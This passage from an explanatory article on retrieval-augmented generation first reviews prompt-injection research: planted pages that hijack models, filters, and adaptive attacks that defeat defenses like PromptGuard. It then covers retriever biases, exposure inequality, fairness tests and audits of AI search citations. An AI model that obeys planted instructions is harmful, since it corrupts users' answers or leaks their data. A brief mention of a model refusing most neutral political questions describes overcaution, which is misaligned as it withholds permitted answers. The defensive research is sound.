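It's also unclear how much the filter reduces hijacking. In a follow-up, all 104 planted pages reached the prompt without the filter, and the filter removed 83 of them. But the two small models tested had no confirmed hijacks even without the filter, so the test couldn't show a reduction. In PIArena, by contrast, a similar Qwen model often obeyed planted instructions. Zhou and colleagues counted a hijack only if the output visibly completed the planted task, and some tasks required enciphering text. In five cases that first looked like hijacks, the model had not produced the requested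 cipher. A low hijack rate can therefore mean that a model tried to obey and failed.

One also cannot estimate the overall rate by multiplying the new exposure by an old hijack rate. With the combined retriever, exposure after filtering was 15% on average but 50% for one type of planted task. The pages that get past the filter are not a random sample, and the model may follow their instructions more or less often than those in the pages the filter removed.

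### Where defenses act

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defenses by where in the system each attack or defense first acts.

| Point in the system | What a defense does there | Attack papers | Defense papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retrieval | Checks documents as they enter the collection, or traces bad answers back to them | 42 | 4 |
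| During retrieval | Filters or reweights search results | 5 | 12 |
| After retrieval | Isolates suspicious passages, or makes the model more resistant to them | 1 | 21 |
| Access to private documents | Limits who can retrieve a document and what answers reveal about it | 16 | 19 |

The SearchInject filter acts during retrieval, and the eight defenses in PIArena act after it. Xu and colleagues see a major gap in the first row, which has 42 attacks and 4 defenses. The gap partly reflects how they counted, since planting a page counts as an attack on the collection even if a later defense could stop it. Many of the 42 attacks also plant false claims instead of commands. Still, many of the later defenses look for text that seems abnormal, so they may miss a fluent page that fits its collection, whereas a check on where the page came from doesn't depend on how it reads.

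Another defense limits the damage after the model has obeyed an injected instruction. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks now resemble the ways people manipulate each other, and detecting them has become as hard as detecting a lie. ChatGPT therefore checks whether it is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. This protects private data, but it wouldn't prevent an attack that only changes the answer, such as by planting a product recommendation.

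### Why a fixed test can flatter a defense

A static test uses the same planted texts against every defense. Developers can tune a defense to those texts, but a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against prompt injection and related attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the attack success rates originally published for most of them were near zero. In PIArena, no attacks succeeded against PromptGuard or PIGuard on two older static benchmarks, but the adaptive attack succeeded 92% of the time against PromptGuard and 79% against PIGuard.

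The gap is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) selected the most successful static attack and the most successful adaptive attack on each defense. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones.

A static attack may also be too weak to test a defense. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense, so its success rate would have been close to zero with any defense added. A failed adaptive attack can be just as uninformative. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a training method against injection, tried an automated attack that adapts to its target, but the attack never received a signal it could use to improve. The paper doesn't count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims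 to static attacks.

Adaptive tests can also show progress. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment against Claude models that browse the web. Improved safeguards around the model lowered the attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%.

Reported rates for newer models are also low, but they are measured differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of attacks hidden in emails, web pages and other content, compared with about 0.05% of direct attacks by a user. These rates are per attempt, so if attempts were independent, an attacker using hidden attacks would succeed at least once in 15 tries about 44% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had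 a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, and never succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, this result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

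## Testing what a retriever prefers with paired documents

Researchers test a retriever for biases (preferences for features other than relevance) by making two versions of a document that differ in one respect, such as length, wording or the social group mentioned. They use the retriever to score both versions against the same query, repeat this for many queries, and check whether one version scores higher more consistently than chance would explain.

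The usual check is a paired t-test. For each query, d is the score of the version with the feature minus the score of the version without it. Then

t = mean of d / standard error

standard error = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of queries. Suppose five queries give differences of 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.0. The mean is 0.2, the standard deviation is about 0.158 and the standard error is 0.158/√5, or about 0.071, so t is about 2.8. With only five queries, a retriever with no preference would produce a t beyond ±2.78 about 5% of the time, so this result is just significant.

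With 250 queries and the same mean and spread, the standard error would shrink to 0.01 and t would rise to 20, although the preference would be no stronger. A large t therefore shows that a preference is real but doesn't measure how strong it is. Values of t can be compared only between tests with the same number of queries, and even then noisier scores lower t without changing the average preference.

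### Short, early and literal matches

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) used this design to test six dense retrievers for several biases. Its test set, ColDeR, comes from Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked facts as a subject, a relation and an object (Albert Einstein, "educated at", University of Zurich). A template turned each fact into a query ("Where was Albert Einstein educated?"). The researchers kept only queries for which a single sentence in the article contained both the subject and the answer. They could then move or remove that sentence and know whether the document still answered the query.

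Each test used 250 queries, so a t beyond ±1.97 was significant.

| Test | First version | Second version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer presence | Opens with the sentence naming Leonessa's sister city | Opens with another sentence about Leonessa | Two Dragon models favored the answer most clearly; Contriever without labeled training did not favor it |
| Position | Answer sentence comes first | Answer sentence comes last | All six favored the early answer |
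| Literal match | Uses the query's form of a name ("Seyhun") | Uses a longer form ("Houshang Seyhoun") | All six favored the exact match (t between 13 and 17) |
| Brevity | Answer sentence alone | Answer sentence followed by the rest of the article | Strong preference for the short version |
| Repetition | Two added sentences repeat the subject's name | Two added sentences don't mention it | Preference for repetition, but a weaker one |

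The answer's presence often affected the scores less consistently than these other features did. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that dense retrievers score short documents higher because they compress each document into one embedding, where unrelated text dilutes the part that answers the query.

In every test except the first, both versions contain the answer, so either would serve a user. Preferring a short passage containing only the answer may even be sensible. These preferences cause harm when the favored document lacks the answer or gives a false one. When the researchers inspected 60 retrieval errors, they linked 33 to long documents, 11 to literal matching and only 2 to position (some errors had several causes). The sample is small, but it suggests that a bias can be highly significant in a paired test and still cause few errors.

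### When the biases combine

Fayyaz and colleagues combined the biases to see whether they could outweigh the presence of the answer. For a question about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeats the game's title twice and then mentions its mixed reviews, but doesn't name the publisher. The other states that Ubisoft published the game, but this sentence is between two copies of a four-sentence text about a town in Nigeria.

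The eight retrievers in this test picked the document with the answer in 0.4% to 8.0% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. ReasonIR-8B, a much larger model than the original six, did best at 8.0%. ColBERTv2, which stores an embedding for every word piece instead of one per document, was second at 7.6%.

The test shows that containing the answer adds too little to a document's score to make up for several unfavorable features at once. These figures don't estimate how often retrievers fail in ordinary use, because the document with the answer is mostly about something else, and few real passages would present a fact this way.

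The researchers then measured how these documents affected the accuracy of answers. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when given the document with the answer, and GPT-4o-mini answered 88.0%. With the favored document, which lacked the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no document. The researchers also added a false sentence to the favored document, such as one naming Electronic Arts as the publisher. Five retrievers preferred this version to the correct document every time, and the sixth did so in 98.8% of cases. Giving the model this version lowered accuracy by 34% compared with giving it no document.

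The model received only the false document in this test. It would probably repeat the false claim less often if the search also returned correct documents, as other studies found when they mixed correct and false passages.

The six main retrievers date from 2021 to 2023. ReasonIR-8B is from 2025, but the researchers tested it only on the combined biases, so ColDeR can't show whether current retrievers have each of the individual biases. There is newer evidence on position bias.

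### Separating position from length

Only long documents can have answers far from the beginning, so a retriever that handles all long documents badly could appear biased against late answers. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark* by comparing answer positions only among documents of similar length.

The PosIR benchmark covers 31 subject areas in ten languages. A language model wrote questions about each document and marked the text that answered them. The researchers kept a question only if two re-rankers (slower models that read the question and document together) and a language model scored the document as less relevant with that text removed.

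PosIR tests complete searches instead of pairs. Within each length group, the researchers sorted the questions into 20 bins by the answer's position and measured ranking quality in each bin, using the normalized discounted cumulative gain introduced earlier. They then computed the position sensitivity index:

PSI = 1 − lowest ranking quality / highest ranking quality

For example, a retriever that scores 0.60 in its best bin and 0.45 in its worst has a PSI of 0.25. The table shows the average for ten retrievers and the individual results for four of the ten. Most of the ten are newer than the retrievers in ColDeR. Lengths are in tokens.

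| Retriever | Up to 512 | Up to 1,024 | Up to 1,536 | Up to 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| inf-retriever-v1 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| KaLM-Embedding-12B | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Position bias thus persists in newer retrievers and usually grows with document length. Most of the ten favored answers near the beginning, but NV-Embed-v2 favored those near the end. The index doesn't show which end a retriever favors. It also depends on only the best and worst of 20 bins, so random variation alone would raise it above zero.

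Results for KaLM-Embedding-12B show why length needs to be considered separately from position. The model's ranking quality fell from 0.74 for the shortest documents to 0.28 for the longest, a far larger drop than position caused within either group. Its developers had trained it mainly on short texts. It had the highest score of the ten models on MMTEB, a widely used retrieval benchmark, so a good result there doesn't guarantee good retrieval from long documents.

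Zeng and colleagues found no clear link between position sensitivity and a model's size or design, and suggested that training data might matter more.

### Where position bias comes from

In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* (May 2026), Yu, Han and Park tested that idea by changing where answers appeared in the training data. They started with eight language models of different designs that had no retrieval training. They trained four versions of each model: one on questions whose answers were in the first third of a document, one on the middle third, one on the last third, and one on an equal mix of all three.

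GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, and three re-rankers had to agree that the intended third of the article matched the question best. Each training set had about 41,000 examples and covered the same range of document lengths.

In all eight models, the position bias matched the training data. After training on early answers, Qwen3-0.6B had a ranking quality of 0.672 when answers came near the start of a passage and 0.407 when they came much later. After training on late answers, the scores were 0.415 and 0.702, respectively.

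Training on the equal mix reduced position sensitivity by 56% to 87% compared with each model's worst one-sided version. Training on early answers is a more informative baseline, because answers tend to come near the beginning of passages in common training sets such as MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with passages labeled as relevant. Compared with that baseline, the equal mix reduced sensitivity by 52% to 86% on the short-passage test. It also gave five of the eight models their highest average ranking quality, and the other three were within 0.007 of their best.

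A model's design still matters. The researchers disabled BERT's position embeddings, which encode where each word stands, and repeated the training. Training on early or late answers then no longer made the model favor either end. At least in BERT, the bias required position information, and the training data determined its direction.

Favoring the beginning can also raise a retriever's score on standard tests. On three datasets from BEIR, a popular collection of retrieval tests, the versions trained on early answers averaged 0.393 and those trained on the equal mix averaged 0.345. The versions trained on early answers scored higher on the two datasets where most of the evidence is near the beginning. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with more widely spread evidence, the equal mix scored higher (0.393 compared with 0.351). Favoring the beginning may therefore help with news articles,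 which usually start with the main facts, but hurt with contracts, where an important clause can come anywhere.

Yu and colleagues used generated questions and left out hard negatives, which are irrelevant passages chosen because they closely resemble relevant ones. Developers often train on hard negatives, so the size of the improvement may differ in a production system.

### Whether rewriting the query removes the biases

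Retraining isn't always possible, but many RAG systems already use a language model to change the query before searching. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, tested whether this reduces the biases found with ColDeR. They compared three basic methods:

- Simple rewriting rewords the query.
- HyDE writes a passage that might answer the query and searches with that passage instead.
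- Query2doc adds such a passage to the original query.

The next table shows the average absolute value of t for six retrievers and four biases, and how many of those 24 combinations had a significant bias. The last three columns show how often three retrievers chose the document with the answer when the biases were combined.

| Query | Average t | Significant biases | RetroMAE | Contriever | COCO-DR |
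|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.72 | 21 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Simple rewriting | 4.02 | 13 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| HyDE | 6.95 | 20 | 2.8% | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| Query2doc | 6.15 | 16 | 2.8% | 3.2% | 18.0% |

Simple rewriting cut the average t by more than half but hardly helped the retrievers find the answer. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to noise. t is the mean difference divided by the standard error, so it falls if the preference shrinks or the scores vary more. In the five-query example above, doubling the spread without changing the mean would cut t from 2.8 to 1.4.

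To distinguish these possibilities, they measured how strongly each retriever's scores correlated with each feature. After simple rewriting, the correlation with the answer's position rose by 373%, from a low starting value of 0.11, and the correlation with repetition more than doubled. Simple rewriting therefore seems to have masked these two biases. It reduced the correlation with document length by only 10%.

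HyDE and Query2doc reduced the correlation with length by about half. They also reduced the correlation with literal matches but increased the correlation with repetition, perhaps because the generated passages often repeat words from the query.

The COCO-DR results show how misleading t can be. HyDE made this retriever choose the document with the answer ten times as often, but also raised its average t from 4.09 to 7.66, which looks like more bias.

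In the combined test, the best retriever was COCO-DR, which chose the right document 26% of the time. It used a version of HyDE in which the researchers had further trained the writing model on the source article for each test pair. An operator wouldn't know in advance which article to use, so the method would probably do worse in practice. Changing the query can't restore information that the document embeddings have lost.

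### Machine-written versions of human passages

Paired documents can also show whether a retriever prefers text written by a language model. Researchers use a model to rewrite human passages without changing their meaning, put both versions in one collection, and see which ranks higher. Dai and colleagues reported in 2024 that neural retrievers tended to favor the machine-written version, and called this source bias. Their Cocktail benchmark, also from 2024, extended the test to many of the BEIR datasets by adding machine-written counterparts to the human passages.

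There are three main explanations:

- **Shared architecture.** Dense retrievers are built on language models, so they may favor text from similar models.
- **Low perplexity.** Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and machine-written text is usually less surprising. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argues that retrievers overrate such text.
- **Training labels.** Passages labeled as relevant in training may share features of style with machine-written text, so a retriever learns to treat those features as signs of relevance.

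Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, first reproduced the original finding with four retrievers, all of which had been trained on MS MARCO. They then compared other retrievers before and after this training. Their measure is

relative difference = 100 × (H − M) / average of H and M

where H and M are the ranking quality for human and machine-written versions, here based only on the top result. A negative value means that the retriever favors machine-written text. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the sum of H and M, which would give half the values in its tables.)

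| Retriever | SciFact, before → after | Natural Questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9 → −25.5 | +17.7 → −22.6 |
| E5 | −117.2 → −37.7 | +51.0 → −17.2 |
| AugTriever Hybrid-TQGen+ | −11.3 → −75.9 | −95.6 → +7.4 |
| AugTriever Hybrid-All | +8.4 → −71.4 | −91.3 → −5.3 |

The results showed no consistent preference before the training. Afterward, seven of the eight favored machine-written text. The paper describes a consistent shift in that direction, but three results that had started with a very strong preference for machine-written text moved the other way. The training seems to have replaced varied preferences with a mostly milder preference for machine-written text.

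Some of these results come from retrievers that performed poorly. After the training, Hybrid-TQGen+ ranked the correct human passage first for only 3.0% of the 300 SciFact queries (about 9) and the machine-written version first for 6.7% (about 20), compared with 21.7% and 24.3% before. The evidence from Contriever is stronger, because the version its developers trained themselves still worked well.

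Other training data had different effects. All four retrievers favored human text after training on human-written passages from Natural Questions. When Contriever trained on machine-written versions of those passages instead, its relative difference fell from +96.4 to −49.7, which means it favored machine text. Training on human text from SciFact had mixed effects.

Xion and Nejdl also tested the perplexity explanation. They used each retriever's own network to measure the perplexity of both versions of a passage and counted how often the version with lower perplexity got the higher relevance score. The rate was close to or below the 50% expected by chance. For Contriever on SciFact, it was 42.2% before training on MS MARCO and 46.1% after.

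### How training labels could create the preference

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found a similar pattern with 13 retrievers and 14 Cocktail datasets. They measured the shares of the top five places that went to human-written and machine-written text, giving higher places more weight. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favored machine-written text on every dataset, though the preference was not always statistically significant. General-purpose embedding models and retrievers not trained on labeled data had mixed preferences.

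The researchers then trained three of the unlabeled retrievers on MS MARCO. Preferences moved toward machine-written text in 34 of 42 combinations of retriever and dataset. In the other eight, an existing preference for machine-written text became weaker, as in Xion and Nejdl's three exceptions. After training, 38 of the 42 combinations favored machine-written text.

Machine-written passages in Cocktail are often shorter than the originals, so the preference for shorter documents found with ColDeR could partly explain why retrievers favor them. But when Huang, Bi and colleagues lengthened the machine-written passages, the retrievers trained on relevance labels still favored them.

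To find out what retrievers might learn from the labels, the researchers compared MS MARCO passages labeled relevant with the rest of the collection. The relevant passages had lower perplexity and slightly more specific words, and machine-written passages differed from human ones in the same ways. However, across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation between perplexity and relevance scores was only −0.02 to −0.03, so perplexity alone explains very little of how these retrievers rank passages.

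A further experiment changed the irrelevant passages used in training. When these were passages labeled relevant to other queries, style did little to distinguish correct passages from incorrect ones, and the preference score averaged only −0.023 on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative values mean a preference for machine-written text. That preference grew to −0.097 when the researchers added hard negatives from the wider collection, and to −0.109 when they used only hard negatives. This fits the training-label explanation, but hard negatives also make the task harder and improve retrieval, so style may not be the only cause.

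The researchers also reduced the preference without retraining. They averaged the difference between the embeddings of machine-written and human passages, scaled it to a vector n of length 1, and removed that component from each passage embedding v:

v′ = v − (v · n)n

On five datasets, this left 10% to 67% of the original preference, depending on the retriever. Much of the preference therefore lies along one direction in the embeddings, but the result doesn't explain how training put it there.

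Training labels are the best-supported of the three explanations. Shared architecture can't account for the results by itself, because the same networks' preferences changed when only their training changed. Low perplexity may be one of the features retrievers learn from labels, but it poorly predicts which version a retriever will choose. Labels don't explain every result, though, since E5 strongly favored machine-written text on SciFact before any labeled training. Huang, Bi and colleagues describe labels as a likely contributor rather than the sole cause.

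### Keyword search and the wording of the query

Keyword retrievers have no neural network that could learn to prefer LLM-generated text, and earlier studies found that they tend to favor human text. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that this was because people had also written the queries. They used GPT-4 to reword the queries and Llama 3 to rewrite the documents in eight datasets, then tested four keyword methods.

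With human-written queries, BM25, the most common of these methods, favored human-written documents on all eight datasets. With machine-written queries, this preference weakened on all eight and sometimes reversed. On a scale from −1 (all machine) to 1 (all human), it fell from 0.366 to 0.014 on ANTIQUE, a set of questions from informal forums, and from 0.118 to −0.016 on HotpotQA.

The researchers explain this by how closely the words in the queries match those in the documents. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

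KL = Σ P_Q(w) · log [P_Q(w) / P_D(w)]

where P_Q(w) and P_D(w) are the frequencies of word w in the queries and documents. The divergence is zero when the frequencies are identical. The difference in mismatch between the human and machine-written collections predicted each method's preference closely, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96.

Huang, Chen and colleagues also warn that measures based on relevance labels can be wrong about which kind of document a retriever prefers. In their example, human documents take six of the top ten places, including the first two, but nobody has judged whether those two are relevant. A score that counts only documents judged relevant is 0.93 for the machine-written documents and 0.68 for the human ones. This is less of a problem in Xion and Nejdl's test, where both versions of a passage have the same label.

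In many RAG systems, a language model writes the search queries. Adding keyword search to such a system may therefore do less to favor human-written sources than tests with human queries suggest.

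## Measuring skew across a whole collection, social groups and cited sources

Paired documents show which of two versions a retriever scores higher, but not how its preferences add up over many queries. A few documents may keep appearing in the results while others never do. Azzopardi and Vinay proposed a measure of this in 2008, called retrievability. Researchers run a large set of queries and count how often each document reaches the top c results:

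r(d) = Σ_q o_q · f(k_dq, c)

Here k_dq is the rank of document d for query q, and f is 1 if the document is in the top c and 0 otherwise. The weight o_q is how likely people are to ask the query. Researchers usually give every query the same weight, so r(d) counts the queries for which d is in the top c.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, then summarizes the counts. With N documents sorted from least to most often retrieved,

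G = Σ_i (2i − N − 1) · r(d_i) / (N · Σ_j r(d_j))

G is 0 if every document appears equally often, and in a large collection it approaches 1 if one document fills every place. Suppose four documents appear 0, 1, 3 and 6 times. The factors 2i − N − 1 are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the numerator is 0 − 1 + 3 + 18 = 20. The denominator is 4 × 10 = 40, so G = 20/40 = 0.5.

A Lorenz curve graphs the same inequality by plotting the share of all appearances that goes to the least retrieved documents. In the example, the bottom half gets 10% of the appearances and the bottom three-quarters gets 40%. If all four documents appeared equally often, the curve would be a straight line. G is twice the area between that line and the curve.

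### How the queries affect the result

Sinha, Mall and Roy (2024), in *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies*, ran five sets of queries through the same keyword search of 528,155 news articles. Four artificial sets, built from words and phrases in the articles, gave Gini coefficients of 0.31 to 0.46. The fifth set, 3.9 million real queries from a 2006 AOL search log, gave 0.60. The number of queries can't explain the gap, because the artificial set with the lowest coefficient was just as large. Sinha and colleagues suggest that AOL's users were mostly looking for particular things they already knew about.

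Which articles were easy to find also depended on the query set. Articles' scores under the real queries had a correlation of at most 0.21 with their scores under an artificial set. A Gini coefficient therefore describes a retriever, a collection and a set of queries together. To compare two retrievers, researchers have to run the same queries on the same documents.

Training data can make exposure more unequal. Click records contain many searches for items that are already popular, and a dense retriever trained on them learns to return those items. In *Improving Content Retrievability in Search with Controllable Query Generation*, Penha, Palumbo and colleagues (2023) at Spotify trained a retriever on machine-generated queries for randomly chosen items instead of clicks. The Gini coefficient fell by 10% on average across music, podcasts and books, and 9% of the music tracks became retrievable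 for the first time.

### Whether exposure should be equal

Documents differ in usefulness, so equal exposure isn't obviously the right goal. A good overview of diabetes should appear more often than a notice about parking at one clinic. A retriever that picked passages at random would be useless, but its Gini coefficient would be close to 0 after enough queries.

Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025) argue in *T-Retrievability* that the usual calculation penalizes good retrievers, because some passages are relevant to more queries than others. They instead group queries by topic, compute a Gini coefficient for each group, and average the results. They used a collection of 8.8 million passages and 101,093 real Bing queries, which software sorted into 5,000 groups by meaning. They gave a passage 1/log(1 + rank) points for each query that placed it in the top 100, rather than just counting its appearances.

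| System | Gini, whole collection | Gini, average topic | Gini, worst topic | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 0.473 | 0.288 | 0.741 | 0.213 |
| SPLADE (keyword search with learned word weights) | 0.395 | 0.306 | 0.580 | 0.446 |
| TCT-ColBERT (dense retriever) | 0.399 | 0.297 | 0.542 | 0.421 |
| BM25, re-ranked by TCT-ColBERT | 0.447 | 0.283 | 0.720 | 0.371 |
| BM25, re-ranked by MonoT5 | 0.443 | 0.282 | 0.712 | 0.396 |

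SPLADE and TCT-ColBERT spread exposure most evenly over the whole collection but least evenly within the average topic. However, the highest and lowest topic averages differ by only 0.024, and in the worst topic SPLADE and TCT-ColBERT did much better than the other systems. When Chang and colleagues grouped the queries by shared words instead of meaning, SPLADE looked much more even relative to the other systems.

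The topic scores must also leave out passages that no query in the group retrieved. An average group has about 20 queries, which can return at most about 2,000 of the 8.8 million passages. If the rest counted as zeros, every system would score above 0.99. But leaving them out hides the most extreme inequality, where a passage is never retrieved. In the example with four documents, dropping the one that never appeared lowers G from 0.5 to 0.33. A retriever that never returned a relevant passage could therefore still look fair.

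Grouping also addresses only part of the objection. It accounts for differences in popularity between topics, but passages on the same topic can differ in quality, and the better ones should appear more often.

### Adding a demographic term to the query

Retrievability treats all documents alike, so it can't show whether a retriever disadvantages a social group. Researchers can test for this by adding a demographic term to a query where the term should make no difference, then comparing the results.

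In *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025) tested whether adding a demographic term to a query changed how many toxic comments were retrieved. They started with 100 texts that a model had to classify as positive, negative or neutral, and added each of 21 terms for race, gender, sexual orientation or age, which made 2,100 pairs of queries. A small dense retriever fetched four passages for each query from about 140,000 online comments, some of which people had labeled as toxic. A pair failed if the number of toxic comments retrieved differed between its two queries, and 599 pairs (28.52%) failed.

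That figure doesn't measure how often the retrieved comments changed, because all four could change without a failure if the number of toxic ones stayed the same. A drop in that number counted as a failure, as did a rise.

Terms for race accounted for 47% of the failures, sexual orientation for 29%, gender for 13% and age for 8%. These are shares of the failures, not failure rates. If all 21 terms were equally disruptive and ten of them named a race, race would still account for about 48% of the failures.

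Since nothing else in the query changed, the added term must have caused the different results. But a retriever is supposed to respond to the words in a query. Adding "Black" makes comments that mention Black people a closer match, and in a collection of online arguments many such comments may be toxic. The test can't distinguish this ordinary matching from prejudice in the embeddings. It also doesn't include neutral terms for comparison, such as "tall" or "left-handed", which might have changed the number of toxic comments nearly as often.

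Oliveira and colleagues also propose a robustness score, which adds the average distance between the two sets of comments to the share of toxicity labels that differ. They treat scores above 1.31, the upper quartile of their 2,100 scores, as critical, so about a quarter of the pairs would have been critical no matter how stable the retriever was.

In the complete system, adding a demographic term changed the final classification in 18.0% of pairs for Mistral 7B, 30.2% for Llama 3.2 3B and 33.0% for an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Race was again the largest category for all three. The researchers conclude that retrieval is the main cause, but the results don't establish this, because the query also gave each model the demographic term, which could have affected its classification directly. All three models used the same retriever, so retrieval alone can't explain why the classification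 changed almost twice as often for Nemotron as for Mistral.

### Matched statements from opposing sides

Another design keeps the question neutral and puts the difference in the documents. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a collection of left- and right-leaning statements in pairs on the same topic, and wrote 200 questions meant to favor neither side. They score each part of the system in the same way:

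score = share favoring the right − share favoring the left

The collection scored 0 because it contained equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning texts. The retriever's top result was left-leaning for 56% of the questions and right-leaning for 44%, which gives a score of −0.12. With 200 questions, a retriever that chose at random would score at least this far from zero about 10% of the time, so this is weak evidence of skew.

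A retriever's clear preference for one side might not be political. One question is about the impacts of animal agriculture on society and the environment. The left-leaning statement mentions "environmental impacts", while the right-leaning one calls eating meat a personal choice and mentions rural economies. The paired tests in the previous section found that retrievers favor literal matches, so a retriever could pick the first statement for its wording.

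The second collection consisted of Wikipedia introductions to historical figures, with questions such as who had an impact as a philosopher. The gender score is the share of women minus the share of men. The collection scored −0.491, so about 75% of the figures were men. The retriever's top results scored −0.8, so 90% were men. Most of the skew was therefore already in the collection. Retrieval increased it, but by an uncertain amount, because the fair comparison is with the share of men in each occupation, which may differ from the share in the whole collection.

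Scoring the language models separately shows that retrieval can reduce one skew and increase another. When Llama 3.1 8B was given one retrieved passage, its score on the political questions moved from −0.72 to −0.30, becoming more balanced because the retrieved statements were nearly balanced. Its score on the gender questions moved from −0.073 to −0.8, exactly matching the retriever's skew.

Refusals can hide a preference because they count as zero. Without retrieval, Google's Gemma 2 9B scored only −0.10 on the political questions, but it refused to answer 89% of them. The two figures imply that 21 of its 22 answers were left-leaning. When given one retrieved passage, it refused only 15.5%.

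To separate the influence of the passages from that of the model, Zhao and colleagues controlled which side each passage came from and fitted the formula

R = Σ_p w_p · E_p + L

where R is the score of the answers, E_p the score of the passages in position p, w_p the influence of that position, and L the part that doesn't depend on the passages. For political questions, the formula explained 90% to 99% of the variation in results that the researchers had held back from the fitting. It was less reliable for gender. With five passages, it explained only 40% of the variation in Gemma's answers, perhaps because Gemma refused so often.

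The design depends on questions with two equally good answers. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that answers to other questions should be split evenly.

### Which sites AI search cites

Outsiders can't control a commercial search engine's documents or retriever, so they can only audit it by submitting questions and recording the sources that the answers cite. Many of these audits apply the Gini coefficient to websites, using citation counts instead of retrieval counts.

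Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, took 500 English queries from MS MARCO, machine-translated them into Chinese, and submitted them to both search engines in June and July 2026. They recorded the sources shown with each AI overview, the generated answer that appears with the ordinary results.

| | Baidu, Chinese queries | Google, Chinese queries |
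|---|---|---|
| Queries with an AI overview | 410 of 500 | 487 of 499 |
| Different sites cited | 443 | 2,843 |
| Share of the most cited site | 27.1% | 6.6% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.895 | 0.500 |

Baidu's most cited sites included its own encyclopedia, question-and-answer service and publishing platform. The audit counted these as separate sites, so grouping them by owner would make Baidu's sources look even more concentrated. The two search engines had only 103 of 3,183 sites in common, but their answers were similar in meaning, so comparing the answers alone would not have revealed how different the sources were.

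Li and colleagues state that they counted each site at most once per overview, but 27.1% of Baidu's 6,154 citations is about 1,670, which is more than the 410 overviews. The figures probably include repeated links to the same site, which would also affect the Gini coefficients. The researchers searched from Milan with translated questions, so users in China may see different sources.

A high Gini coefficient doesn't always mean that a few sites dominate. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analyzed about 33,000 citations of news outlets in conversations from March to May 2025:

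| Provider | News outlets cited | Share of the top 20 outlets | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 707 | 67.3% | 0.83 |
| Perplexity | 1,430 | 28.5% | 0.77 |
| Google | 881 | 31.9% | 0.69 |

Perplexity had a higher Gini coefficient than Google, although its top 20 outlets had a smaller share. It cited many more outlets, a large number of them only once or twice, and this long tail raises the coefficient. For example, a system that cites three sites 1, 3 and 6 times has a coefficient of 0.33. If it also cited five new sites once each, the top site's share would fall from 60% to 40%, but the coefficient would rise to 0.38. Reporting the top sites' share as well keeps readers from mistaking a long tail for heavier reliance on the top sites.

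Studies disagree about whether AI search narrows the range of sources. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 55,936 queries to six AI search engines and to ordinary Google and Bing. All six had lower Gini coefficients than the ordinary engines, and most cited less popular sites. 37% of all domains appeared only in AI results. But in *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found that Google's AI Overviews linked to the 1,000 most visited sites more often than ordinary Google results did, and to little-visited sites less often.

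The two studies examined different products and used different popularity rankings, so both results may be correct. AI search also shows users fewer sources at a time. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, an AI answer cited 4.3 pages on average, while an ordinary results page listed 10.3. A set of answers can cover many sites even if each answer relies on very few.

### AI-written pages among the sources

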